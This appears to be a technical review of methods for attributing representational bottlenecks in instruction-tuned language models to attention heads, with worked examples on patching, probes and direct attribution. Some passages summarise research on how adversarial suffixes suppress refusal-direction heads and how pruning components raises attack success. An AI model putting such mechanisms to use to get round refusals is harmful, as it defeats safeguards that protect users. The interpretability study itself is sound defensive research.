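# Attributing a representational bottleneck to attention heads in instruction-tuned language models: methods and limits

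## Attention heads, the residual stream and the question of what causes a bottleneck

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. When a chat model follows an instruction, refuses a request or chooses the next step of a program, most of the information behind that behaviour may pass through a bottleneck, such as one layer, one position in the text or a few directions in the model's internal state. Researchers who find a bottleneck then try to identify which parts of the network put the information there. The usual candidates are attention heads, small parallel units that copy information from one position in the text to another. A model with eight billion parameters can have more than a thousand of them.

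### The residual stream

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or word fragments. A language model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a prediction of the next token, adds a token to the text and repeats the procedure.

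Neither block overwrites the vector that it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, so the vector at any depth is a running sum of everything that came before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. For token position $t$ and layer $\ell$, with $H$ heads in the layer,

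$$x_t^{\ell} = x_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_t^{\ell,h} + m_t^{\ell},$$

where $a_t^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m_t^{\ell}$ the output of the MLP. Unrolled down to the first layer, the state is the token's starting vector plus one term for every head and every MLP so far. It is common to say that a head "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, which means only that the head takes its input there and adds its output there.

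### What one head adds

A head's output takes three steps to compute. At every position $i$ the head multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector $v_i$. It then mixes the value vectors of all positions up to $t$, using attention weights $A_{t,i}$ that are positive and sum to one. Finally it multiplies the mixture by an output matrix:

$$a_t^{h} = W_O^{h} \sum_{i \le t} A_{t,i}^{h}\, v_i^{h}.$$

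The head calculates the attention weights separately, from a query vector at position $t$ and a key vector at each position $i$. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the larger the weight on that key's position. The weights therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O^h$ determine what information it takes and which directions of the residual stream it writes to.

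Textbooks usually present the last step differently. They stack the mixtures $r^1, \dots, r^H$ of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by a single matrix $W_O$, the output projection, which makes the layer look like one inseparable operation. Elhage and colleagues cut $W_O$ into one block of columns per head and observed that

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}.$$

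The two forms are equal, but the second gives each head its own term, which makes attribution to heads possible. Any linear measurement of the residual stream, such as its projection onto one direction, splits into a sum with one term per head. A researcher can read off these terms or replace one of them without changing the rest of the layer.

The sum shows exactly what each head added, but not why. Suppose a head in layer 10 moves a fact to some middle position of the prompt, and a head in layer 20 copies it from there to the last position. In the sum at the last position, the fact is attributed only to the layer-20 head, although that head would have had nothing to copy without the earlier one. Layer normalisation, a smaller complication, rescales the stream before each block by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so changing one head's output slightly alters the scale of every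 other term. Elhage and colleagues left it out for simplicity, as they did the bias terms, and most later work does the same, with a note to that effect.

### From the stream to a prediction

To predict the next token, the model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's vector. Because a dot product distributes over a sum, a logit also splits by head. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much different parts of a prompt contribute to the first token of a response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Researchers mostly report the natural logarithm of the probability, in nats. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

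*TPA* (2025), a method for detecting invented answers, points out that heads' separate effects on a token's probability don't add up to their combined effect, and then moves its own attribution to logits. If two candidate tokens have equal logits and two heads each raise the first token's logit by 1, either head alone raises that token's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a gain of 0.23. Both together raise it to 0.88, a gain of 0.38, which is less than the 0.46 sum of their separate gains. Their logit gains do add, giving a combined gain of 2.

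### Instruction tuning and the chat template

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text gives a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then trains it to respond to requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. Preference optimisation raises the probability of the better of two responses relative to the worse. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) chose the open OLMo-2 models to study how models represent instructions, because OLMo-2 comes in base, fine-tuned and preference-optimised versions, each built from the one before.

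Software wraps every message to an instruction-tuned model in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that open and close each turn and name the speaker. In the Qwen3 prompts printed in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the last tokens before the response are a marker that opens a turn, the word "assistant" and a line break. Gemma 3 prompts use "model" instead of "assistant". The model therefore predicts the first token of the response from the residual stream at the line break, which initially contains no information about the user's request. Attention heads supply all of that information, because no other component moves information between positions.

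Template tokens can themselves strongly influence the response. Qwen3 models can reason at length before they answer, and to switch this off the template adds an empty reasoning block of four tokens. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced how that block affects the response in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads. When they cut attention from the response to the block in every head, the model's next-token predictions closed 89% of the gap to its predictions in reasoning mode, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cutting it in only the 5% of heads that attend most to the block closed 72% of the gap, while cutting it in the same number of randomly chosen heads closed 3%. A few dozen heads therefore account for most of the block's effect on the response through attention, at least on the prewritten responses used in this test.

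### How much is due to a head, and compared with what?

Let the bottleneck be a single direction, a vector $d$ of length one, in the residual stream at one layer and one position. The bottleneck readout is the projection $r = d \cdot x$, a single number. How much of $r$, on a given prompt, is due to head $h$? The question has no answer yet, because "due to" compares two situations and the question describes only one. A complete version states what the head's output $a_h$ would otherwise have been:

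$$\Delta_h(a') = r(a_h) - r(a_h \leftarrow a'),$$

the readout in the ordinary run minus the readout in a run where $a'$ replaces the head's output.

The choice of $a'$ can change the answer completely. Bigoulaeva and colleagues use pairs of instructions that share the same query, such as one that asks whether an animal can fly and one that asks for its typical colour. Imagine a head that adds 5 to the readout on a flight prompt and 4 on a colour prompt, and suppose that no component between the head and the readout reacts to a change in it. On a flight prompt, the head's share is then:

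| What replaces the head's output | What the replacement adds to the readout | Share due to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero: the head is absent | 0 | 5 |
| Its average over flight and colour prompts in equal numbers | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Its average over flight prompts only | 5 | 0 |
| Its output on the matching colour prompt | 4 | 1 |

All four shares are correct. The 5 includes a large constant that the head adds regardless of the instruction. The 1 is the part that distinguishes the two instructions, so it is the figure to report if the researcher is interested in the bottleneck because it separates one task from another. This head could rank at the top by the first row and near the bottom by the last.

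Some heads mostly add a constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) replaced the outputs of all first-layer heads in a small model of number sequences with their averages. The squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which is still tiny and suggests that those outputs hardly depend on the input. Setting such a head's output to zero can still wreck a model whose later layers rely on the constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", and researchers have instead tried averages, values from other prompts and optimised constants.

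The choice between replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with an average sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut performance by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with averages, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than averages in image-recognition networks. No general correction converts one figure into another, so an attribution is hard to interpret unless it states which replacement was used.

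### Carrying, sufficing, being necessary, computing

Even with the alternative fixed, "this head is responsible for the bottleneck" can mean four things. A head *carries* information, such as which task the prompt set, if a simple classifier trained on the head's output can decode it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguished kinds of questions about digits with 92% accuracy from one head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but notes that this doesn't show that the model uses the information. A head, or a set of heads, is *necessary* if the behaviour fails when the alternative replaces its output. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when only its competitors are disabled. It *computes* something if its output contains a result that was not already present in its input. Attention weights don't establish necessity, sufficiency or computation.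 Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments from 2019 in which very different attention patterns gave the same predictions.

A head can be sufficient without being necessary, as when two heads deliver the same information and either one is enough. It can also be necessary without carrying any information about the task, if it adds only a constant. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the first case in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Sen Sharma and colleagues used prompts that listed small programming tasks, and selected 122 heads whose outputs, when moved to another prompt, made the model start on the original prompt's task. The intact model wrote the next task correctly 92.5% of the time. When these 122 were the only heads in the upper layers that could still attend to the task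 description and the code so far, the model succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 10.3% when 122 random heads kept that access. The set is therefore close to sufficient, given that the lower layers and all MLPs still worked. But blocking that access for only the same 122 heads reduced success just to 85.4%. Blocking it for a wider set of 250 heads reduced success to 15.8%, while blocking it for 250 random heads had no effect.

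An appendix to the same work reports that earlier layers have already determined which task comes next by the time most of these heads act. This suggests that many of the heads mainly transmit that choice rather than compute it.

### Where the question comes from

The word "bottleneck" has several meanings in this line of work, which no single paper founded. Elhage and colleagues applied it to the residual stream as a whole, which has far fewer dimensions than the components that communicate through it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that a compact summary of the instruction forms at its last token, before the model reaches the query, and took this as a sign of a possible information bottleneck. Sen Sharma and colleagues use "causal bottleneck" to mean a set of heads. The methods also come from several sources. The per-head sum comes from the study of toy transformers, the removal of heads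 from 2019 work on which heads a model can do without, and the swapping of activations between prompts from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

To attribute a bottleneck to attention heads, a researcher first has to show that the bottleneck exists and identify its kind, then measure what each head contributes to it. Removing heads and swapping their activations between prompts tests which contributions matter. These tests have to account for heads that compensate for one another and include controls for effects that any similar intervention would have. A comparison with the base model can then show whether the arrangement arose during instruction tuning or was already present after pretraining.

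## Establishing that there is a bottleneck, and of which kind

Researchers use the word "bottleneck" for three claims about a model's internal states. The geometric claim is that the states occupy only a few of the available dimensions. The positional claim is that the model collects the information it uses from an instruction at one token. The directional claim is that a single direction or a small subspace carries a variable, such as which task the prompt sets. Any one of these claims can be true without the other two, so each needs its own test.

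### Few dimensions

To measure how many dimensions a set of states occupies, stack the states as the rows of a matrix $X$ and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $XX^\top$. Each eigenvalue is the part of the states' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to one. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

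$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If $k$ directions have equal shares, the effective rank is $k$. Unequal shares lower it:

| Shares | Entropy (nats) | Effective rank | Directions needed for 99% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 3 |

Some researchers use the name "effective rank" for the count in the last column, so two published values may not be comparable.

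In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the token states within single prompts. In Pythia-410M, a small model that reads text from left to right, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, which they call a "compression valley". The valley was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to one billion parameters. BERT, which reads in both directions, kept high entropy throughout, while an image model that predicts patches in sequence also had a valley. Skean and colleagues concluded that left-to-right prediction leads a network to filter out detail in its middle layers, but they left the cause to future research.

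*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces the fall in entropy to the first token of the prompt, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. In an early layer, the length of this token's state grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, producing extreme values known as massive activations. Entropy falls at the same point, and many attention heads begin to direct much of their attention to the first token, making it an "attention sink". Across six models and 7,500 school mathematics problems, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's state and in entropy had a correlation of −0.9.

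The link between the massive activation and the valley is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest share satisfies

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other states align with the first. When $M$ is far larger than $R$, $p_1$ is close to one whatever the other states look like. Take a prompt of 100 tokens in which the first state has length 100, the other 99 have length 1, and all 100 are perpendicular to one another. The first direction then has a share of 0.99, and the effective rank is 1.1. Without the first token it is 99. The measurement reports extreme compression although the states of the actual text are as spread out as they could be.

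In LLaMA3 8B, one huge state written by an MLP causes the entropy valley. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first layer's MLP adds at the first token, entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads that use the first token as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces massive activations to the normalisation and MLP weights of a single layer, after which residual connections carry them forward. Consistent with this, Skean and colleagues had earlier found the sharp drop in entropy only after the residual additions, and much milder compression in the raw outputs of the attention and MLP blocks.

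An MLP produces such a valley, so ranking attention heads by their contribution to it would not identify its cause. The valley also can't be where the model stores the instruction. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token's state is the same in every prompt that begins with the same marker and can't distinguish one instruction from another.

Some models behave differently from LLaMA3 8B. In Pythia-410M, the deletion removed the valley but left the attention sinks in place. In Gemma 7B, the first state starts out long and the others get shorter. A researcher who finds low effective rank should therefore recompute it without the first token, and again after scaling every state to the same length. In the example above, these checks give effective ranks of 99 and 100.

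Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still regard the middle layers as a stage of useful compression. Their evidence is that simple classifiers trained on a model's states do best between 25% and 75% of its depth, a range that overlaps with the valley. The overlap is suggestive, but other things also change at that depth. Retraining the classifiers after deleting the MLP's output would be a more direct test.

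The result also depends on which states go into the matrix. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, took only the last token of each prompt and pooled its states over many multiple-choice questions. They estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the states locally, even if they lie on a curved surface. One of their estimators uses the ratio of each state's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. The median ratio falls from 2 in one dimension to about 1.07 in ten, because distances become more alike as dimensions are added. Across 28 models, intrinsic dimension rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell, most clearly in the MLP outputs. Joshi and colleagues thus found states most varied in the middle of the network, where Skean and colleagues found them most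 compressed.

These findings don't conflict, since one concerns different tokens within one prompt and the other concerns the same position across many prompts. Pooling across prompts is more relevant to a bottleneck that carries the instruction, because the instruction has to vary for us to measure how many dimensions it takes up. Even then, effective rank reflects how much the states vary along each direction, not how much the model relies on it, so a direction with 1% of the variance may still control the response.

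### One token

The most detailed evidence that a model summarises an instruction at one token comes from the patching experiments of Bigoulaeva and colleagues. Four of their eight tasks formed two pairs, with the same queries used for both tasks in a pair. One pair asked for an adjective's antonym or its comparative, and the other asked for an animal's colour or whether it can fly. The remaining four tasks came from BigBench, a public collection of test tasks, and included judging metaphors and counting objects. The researchers first checked that most of the models could follow most of the instructions, since a model that can't do a task may have no representation of it to find.

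The experiment has three runs. In the first, the model receives the instruction and the query, and the researchers save the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, always a full stop or colon. In the second, a meaningless filler token replaces the whole instruction. In the third, the researchers repeat the second run but copy the saved state into the filler's position at one or more layers. If the right answer becomes more likely than in the second run, the copied state contains usable information about the instruction, because the model has no other source for it.

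Their main outcome was the change in reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer is the model's top prediction, 0.5 if it is second and 0.1 if it is tenth. They preferred this to the answer's logit because copying a state with a large norm can raise the logits of all tokens at once. This could matter at punctuation, since massive activations also occur on delimiters. The table gives the largest gain for the base, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) versions of the one-billion-parameter models. Where combinations tie, it lists one of them.

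| Task | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 (layers 1 and 14) | 0.14 (layer 3) | 0.13 (layers 3 and 14) |
| Comparative | 0.08 (layer 1) | 0.08 (layer 0) | 0.07 (layer 0) |
| Colour | 0.15 (layers 6 and 13) | 0.11 (layers 3 and 13) | 0.12 (layers 0 and 13) |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 (layers 4 and 8) | 0.05 (layers 3 and 7) | 0.04 (layers 3 and 7) |

The copied state clearly helps on some tasks, but the gains in reciprocal rank are modest on a scale that runs to 1. A gain of 0.17 would move an answer from fifth place to between second and third. On the BigBench tasks, no combination of layers raised the reciprocal rank by more than 0.01 in either tuned one-billion-parameter model. The seven-billion-parameter SFT model gained 0.14 on a sarcasm task and 0.04 or less on the other BigBench tasks with results. The last instruction token therefore carries part of what the model needs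 for some tasks, but little that this test can detect for others.

A linear classifier gave much more uniform results. Bigoulaeva and colleagues collected 200 rephrasings of each instruction and trained the classifier to identify the task from the state at the last token. It was over 98% accurate in both base and tuned models, so the tasks are already separable at this position before instruction tuning. But the instructions also differ in subject matter, so the classifier would do well even if the state recorded only whether the text was about animals or adjectives.

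#### When two layers do more than the sum of each

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report that the summaries are superadditive. If $f(i)$ is the gain from copying the state at layer $i$ alone and $f(i,j)$ the gain from copying it at both layers, then

$$f(i,j) \ge f(i) + f(j).$$

In the base model, for example, layers 4 and 8 together gained 0.17 on flight, while no single layer gained more than about 0.05, so the pair gained more than the sum of their separate gains. If this is common, a researcher who tests components, including attention heads, one at a time will underrate those that work only in combination.

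It is unclear how often pairs of layers are superadditive. In the SFT model, layer 3 alone did as well on antonyms as the best pair. In the one-billion-parameter base model, on a task about whether a reply implies yes or no, layer 0 raised the right answer's logit by 0.93 and layer 1 by 0.98, but the two together raised it by only 1.02, much less than the sum. Some pairs satisfy the superadditivity inequality trivially. These models have layers 0 to 15, and a state copied in at layer 15 can't affect the prediction because no later attention block can move it to the last token. The pair of layers 3 and 15 therefore always matches layer 3 alone, which counts as superadditive under a "greater than or equal" rule.

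Using reciprocal rank as the metric can also produce superadditivity on its own. Suppose the right answer starts in fourth place and each layer halves its rank. Either layer alone moves the answer to second place, which raises the reciprocal rank by 0.25. Both layers together move it to first, which raises the reciprocal rank by 0.75, more than the 0.50 sum of the separate gains. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also find superadditivity in logits, where this explanation doesn't apply.

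Their significance tests don't establish superadditivity. For each prompt, they scored the inequality as 1 if it held and 0 if it didn't, then ran a t-test on the scores. The t-values are all negative and mostly near −1,000, which is consistent with comparing the scores with 50 instead of 0.5. That comparison would make any set of zeros and ones look overwhelmingly significant. If they did use 50, the t-value for layers 4 and 8 in the base model implies that the inequality held on about 57 of 100 prompts, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The average gains still support superadditivity on the flight task, but the claim that it holds for all models and tasks needs a new test.

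#### Base and tuned models, and the paths out of the token

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found superadditive combinations in all three versions and concluded that tuning refines the summaries without changing their nature. The effective layers did shift, as the table shows, and the SFT and DPO models resemble each other more than either resembles the base model. At seven billion parameters, the researchers report larger gains after tuning. At one billion, the differences are noisier, and on the flight task the base model gained more than three times as much as either tuned version.

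To study how the model uses the summary, they traced paths from each token to the output. They replaced every MLP and normalisation step with a linear map that matches it on the given prompt, which turns the whole computation into a sum over paths. There were too many paths to follow them all, so they followed each head only to the token it attended to most, or in some runs to the top two or three. They then kept the paths that placed the right answer among the model's top 100 tokens. They ran this analysis only on the one-billion-parameter models because of memory limits.

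The last instruction token generally sent out the most of these paths, but the flight instruction was an exception. It has two sentences, the second of which only asks for "yes" or "no", and the full stop after the first sentence sent out more paths than the one after the second. A summary may therefore form wherever an instruction is complete, so a researcher who examines only the last token could miss it.

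The early layers used nearly the same heads for different tasks, while the later layers used different ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues interpret the summary as a "circuit selector", which shared early heads build and whose content determines which later heads become active. They also argue that only instruction tuning gives the summary this role. The evidence is weakest for the later layers, which matter most to this interpretation. On the adjective tasks, the sets of active heads found by following one token per head and by following two overlapped by 0.81 to 0.91 in layers 0 and 1 (1 means identical sets), but only by 0.18 to 0.48 in the later layers they examined. Path tracing also involves no intervention, so it can be used to choose heads to test but not to show that the response depends on them.

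### One direction

Suppose the state at some token does contain the task. A directional claim adds that a particular direction carries it. The simplest way to find a candidate is to average the states over prompts of each kind and subtract:

$$d = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert},$$

where $\mu_A$ is the mean state on prompts with instruction A and $\mu_B$ the mean on prompts with instruction B. The bottleneck readout is then $r = d \cdot x$. This difference-in-means direction includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the A prompts are longer or more polite, $d$ partly encodes length or politeness, which is a reason to use pairs that share a query and differ only in the instruction.

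Another option is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to tell A from B and use its weights as the direction. A probe often separates the prompts better, but its direction can be a worse guide to what the model uses. Imagine a state with two coordinates,

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n,$$

where $s$ is +1 for instruction A and −1 for B, and $n$ is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 5. The difference in means points along $x_1$, because $x_2$ has the same average on both kinds of prompt. Classifying by the sign of $x_1$ is right only 58% of the time. A probe can learn to compute $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise and is right every time, yet half of its weight falls on a coordinate that by itself contains no information about the instruction. If the later layers use only $x_1$, the probe has found a calculation that the model never performs.

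To find out whether later components use a direction, change the readout and observe the behaviour. The edit

$$x' = x + (r^{*} - d \cdot x)\,d$$

sets the readout to a chosen value $r^{*}$ and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. If setting an A prompt's readout to a typical B value makes the model follow instruction B, the direction controls the behaviour. The value should come from real prompts, because a model may react to an extreme state in ways that have nothing to do with the variable. For a subspace the procedure is the same, with several directions changed at once. If editing one direction has no effect even though a probe reads the variable perfectly, the model may rely on another direction, another position or nothing at this site.

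### Bottlenecks built into the architecture

Some models have a bottleneck by design. In multi-head latent attention, introduced with DeepSeek-V2, each layer compresses the residual stream at every token into one short vector, and all heads compute their values and most of each key from it. Storing this vector for earlier tokens, instead of full keys and values, saves memory during generation. The architecture shows that this bottleneck exists, but finding out what information passes through it still requires experiments.

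S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 114-million-parameter model of this kind and fine-tuned it on simple children's stories. The compressed vector has 128 dimensions, compared with 512 in the residual stream. The compression matrix's "effective rank", which they define as the number of directions needed for 99% of the total, averaged 59 out of 128 and ranged from 44 to 88 across the 24 layers. They computed this from the weights rather than the states, so it describes what the matrix can transmit but doesn't show what it transmits on real text.

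They also trained probes on both vectors. At layer 12 the results were:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy from the compressed vector | Accuracy from the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| The token itself | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the text (16 ranges) | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| The next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

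S and colleagues conclude that the compressed vector keeps content and discards position, which reaches the keys by a separate route. "Discards" is too strong, since the 21.7% for position is more than three times the 6.25% expected from guessing. The perfect retention in the top row also needs a baseline. If only one token in twenty is a character, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time.

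Layer 12 also contains all five of the model's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The probe can read character information from the vector that feeds these heads, but S and colleagues note that only a targeted intervention could show that the heads use it. They ranked the layers by adding noise to the first few tokens, measuring how much each layer's compressed vector changed, and multiplying that change by the drop in the correct token's probability. Layer 15 ranked highest. They call this result correlational because they never restored a vector to see whether the prediction recovered.

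An architectural bottleneck is also in a different place from the other kinds. The compressed vector is an input to the heads of its own layer, so only heads in earlier layers can have written to it. The compression restricts only what the heads can copy from a token, while that token's full 512-dimensional state continues along the residual stream.

### Checks to make before examining heads

Before ranking heads by what they write to a site, a researcher should know how much of the behaviour depends on that site. Let $Y$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of the answer that fits instruction A minus the logit of the answer that fits B. Let $Y_1$ be its value in the clean run and $Y_0$ its value in the corrupted run. Activation patching then gives two fractions:

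$$S = \frac{Y_{0 \leftarrow 1} - Y_0}{Y_1 - Y_0}, \qquad N = \frac{Y_1 - Y_{1 \leftarrow 0}}{Y_1 - Y_0}.$$

Here $Y_{0 \leftarrow 1}$ is the outcome when the site's clean state replaces its state in the corrupted run, and $Y_{1 \leftarrow 0}$ is the outcome of the reverse replacement. $S$ measures sufficiency and $N$ measures necessity. The remainder, $1 - N$, estimates how much of the effect bypasses the site.

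Suppose $Y_1$ is 4 and $Y_0$ is 0. Copying the clean state into the corrupted run raises the outcome from 0 to 3, so $S$ is 0.75. Copying the corrupted state into the clean run lowers it from 4 to 1.5, so $N$ is about 0.63 and the bypass about 0.37. Sufficiency and bypass sum to more than one, which can happen when some information reaches the output both through the site and around it. A high $S$ with a low $N$ suggests that copies of the information exist elsewhere. A low $S$ with a high $N$ suggests that the site matters but works only together with something outside it. The bypass figure can be too high if later components compensate for the replaced state, which they might not do in an ordinary run.

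The filler experiment of Bigoulaeva and colleagues tests sufficiency. It can't measure the bypass, because removing the instruction from the prompt also removes every other route. In an ordinary prompt, each query token can attend directly to every instruction token. One can test the positional claim there by blocking attention from all later tokens to every instruction token except the last. If the model still follows the instruction, the last token is enough in normal use. Blocking attention to only the last token tests whether the model needs it.

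The fractions also depend on the size of the site. The residual stream at one layer, taken over all token positions, always gives $S = N = 1$, because everything the later layers receive passes through it. This is true of every layer in every model, so it isn't evidence of a bottleneck. High fractions are informative only when the site is small, such as one position at one layer or a few directions at that position.

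A large bypass also limits how much attribution to heads can explain. With the numbers above, even a perfect account of which heads write to the site would explain only about 63% of the difference in behaviour between the two instructions.

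## Measuring what each head writes into the bottleneck

Once a researcher has a site and a direction that later layers use, the simplest way to divide the readout among heads is to project each head's output onto the direction. For head $h$ and a direction $d$ of length one, the direct write is

$$w_h = d \cdot a_h.$$

Researchers call this direct feature attribution. In direct logit attribution, the direction is a token's unembedding vector, which the model uses to compute that token's logit. Both methods need only one ordinary run per prompt, so they can score every head in a large model with little compute.

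*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used direct feature attribution to study adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that stop a chat model from refusing a harmful request. The bottleneck was a refusal direction in the residual stream, and the paper examined the eight heads that wrote most strongly to it on harmful instructions. With the adversarial suffix appended, these heads wrote much less to the direction at the last token than they did with no suffix or a random one.

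### Why the writes add up

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the readout splits exactly into one term per component:

$$r = d \cdot x = d \cdot e + \sum_{h} d \cdot a_h + \sum_{\ell} d \cdot m_\ell,$$

where $e$ is the token's starting vector, and the sums run over all heads and MLPs before the site. A researcher can add up the terms and compare the total with the measured readout. If they differ by more than rounding error, the calculation has left something out, such as a bias term.

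Each head's write also splits by source token. Because the head's output is a weighted mixture of value vectors,

$$d \cdot a_t^h = \sum_{i \le t} A_{t,i}^h \,\big(d \cdot W_O^h v_i^h\big).$$

The bracket is what the head would write if it attended only to token $i$, and the attention weight scales it.

The formula also shows why a high attention weight isn't evidence of a large write. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token of the prompt, where the bracket is 0.1, and 0.1 on an instruction token, where the bracket is 20. The first token contributes 0.09 to the readout and the instruction token contributes 2. An attention map would make the instruction token look unimportant, although it supplies 96% of the head's write.

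*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses per-token logit contributions to find heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. It argues that attention-based scores generalise poorly because they ignore whether the information copied from each position favours the answer. In the refusal experiment, the suffix shifted the eight heads' attention from the harmful instruction to tokens that contributed less to the refusal direction, without changing the total amount of attention.

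### Large writes that explain little

A head's direct write is its contribution relative to zero. To explain why two prompts produce different behaviour, a researcher needs the change in each head's write between a clean run, on a prompt that produces the behaviour, and a corrupted run, on a matched prompt that doesn't. The example below uses invented numbers. Both prompts end in the same token, so that token's starting vector can't contribute to the difference, and the example sets that term to zero.

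| Component | Clean run | Corrupted run | Difference | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 83% |
| Head B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Head C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Head D | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −20% |
| All MLPs | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 30% |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 100% |

Head B makes the second-largest write in the clean run, but it writes almost the same amount in the corrupted run, so it accounts for only 0.1 of the 3.0 difference between the runs. Head D's change reduces the difference from 3.6 to 3.0, which is why the positive shares add up to more than 100%. The MLPs account for more of the difference than any head except A, and an analysis that listed only heads would miss their contribution.

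*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) applies the difference version to refusal. For each component it takes the mean output on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones, and projects the result onto the refusal direction. If that direction is itself the normalised difference in mean states, the contributions of all components $c$ have a convenient total:

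$$\sum_c d \cdot (\mu_c^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_c^{\text{harmless}}) = \lVert \mu^{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{harmless}} \rVert.$$

Each component then accounts for a share of the distance between the harmful and harmless prompts, and part of that distance can come from the harmless prompts. The analysis found that attention components tend to write against the refusal direction, or at right angles to it, on harmless prompts. A component that writes +1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones gets a score of 2, half of which comes from the harmless prompts.

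The MLPs in layers 12 and 14 of Qwen3-4B had negative scores, meaning that they reduced the separation. Pruning tests nevertheless indicated that removing them would raise the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past the model's refusals, by about 0.1. A component can therefore reduce the separation on average and still contribute to refusal, perhaps through other directions or later components.

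Scoring heads only by their mean write can favour heads like B. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scores heads by their mean projection onto a target direction. For a direction shared by refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety, it then removes or patches the top five heads and compares the change in projection with the change from doing the same to random heads.

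### What normalisation changes

The bottleneck readout splits exactly because nothing stands between the residual stream and the projection. Before computing logits, however, most current models divide the final state by the root mean square of its entries, $s(x)$, and multiply each entry by a learned weight. With these weights in a vector $g$ and unembedding vectors $u_y$ and $u_{y'}$, the difference between two tokens' logits is

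$$\frac{q \cdot x}{s(x)}, \qquad q = g \odot (u_y - u_{y'}),$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If the researcher holds $s$ at its value in the actual run, the terms $q \cdot a_h / s$ add up exactly. They describe that run correctly, but they don't predict what would happen if a head's output changed, because $s$ would change too.

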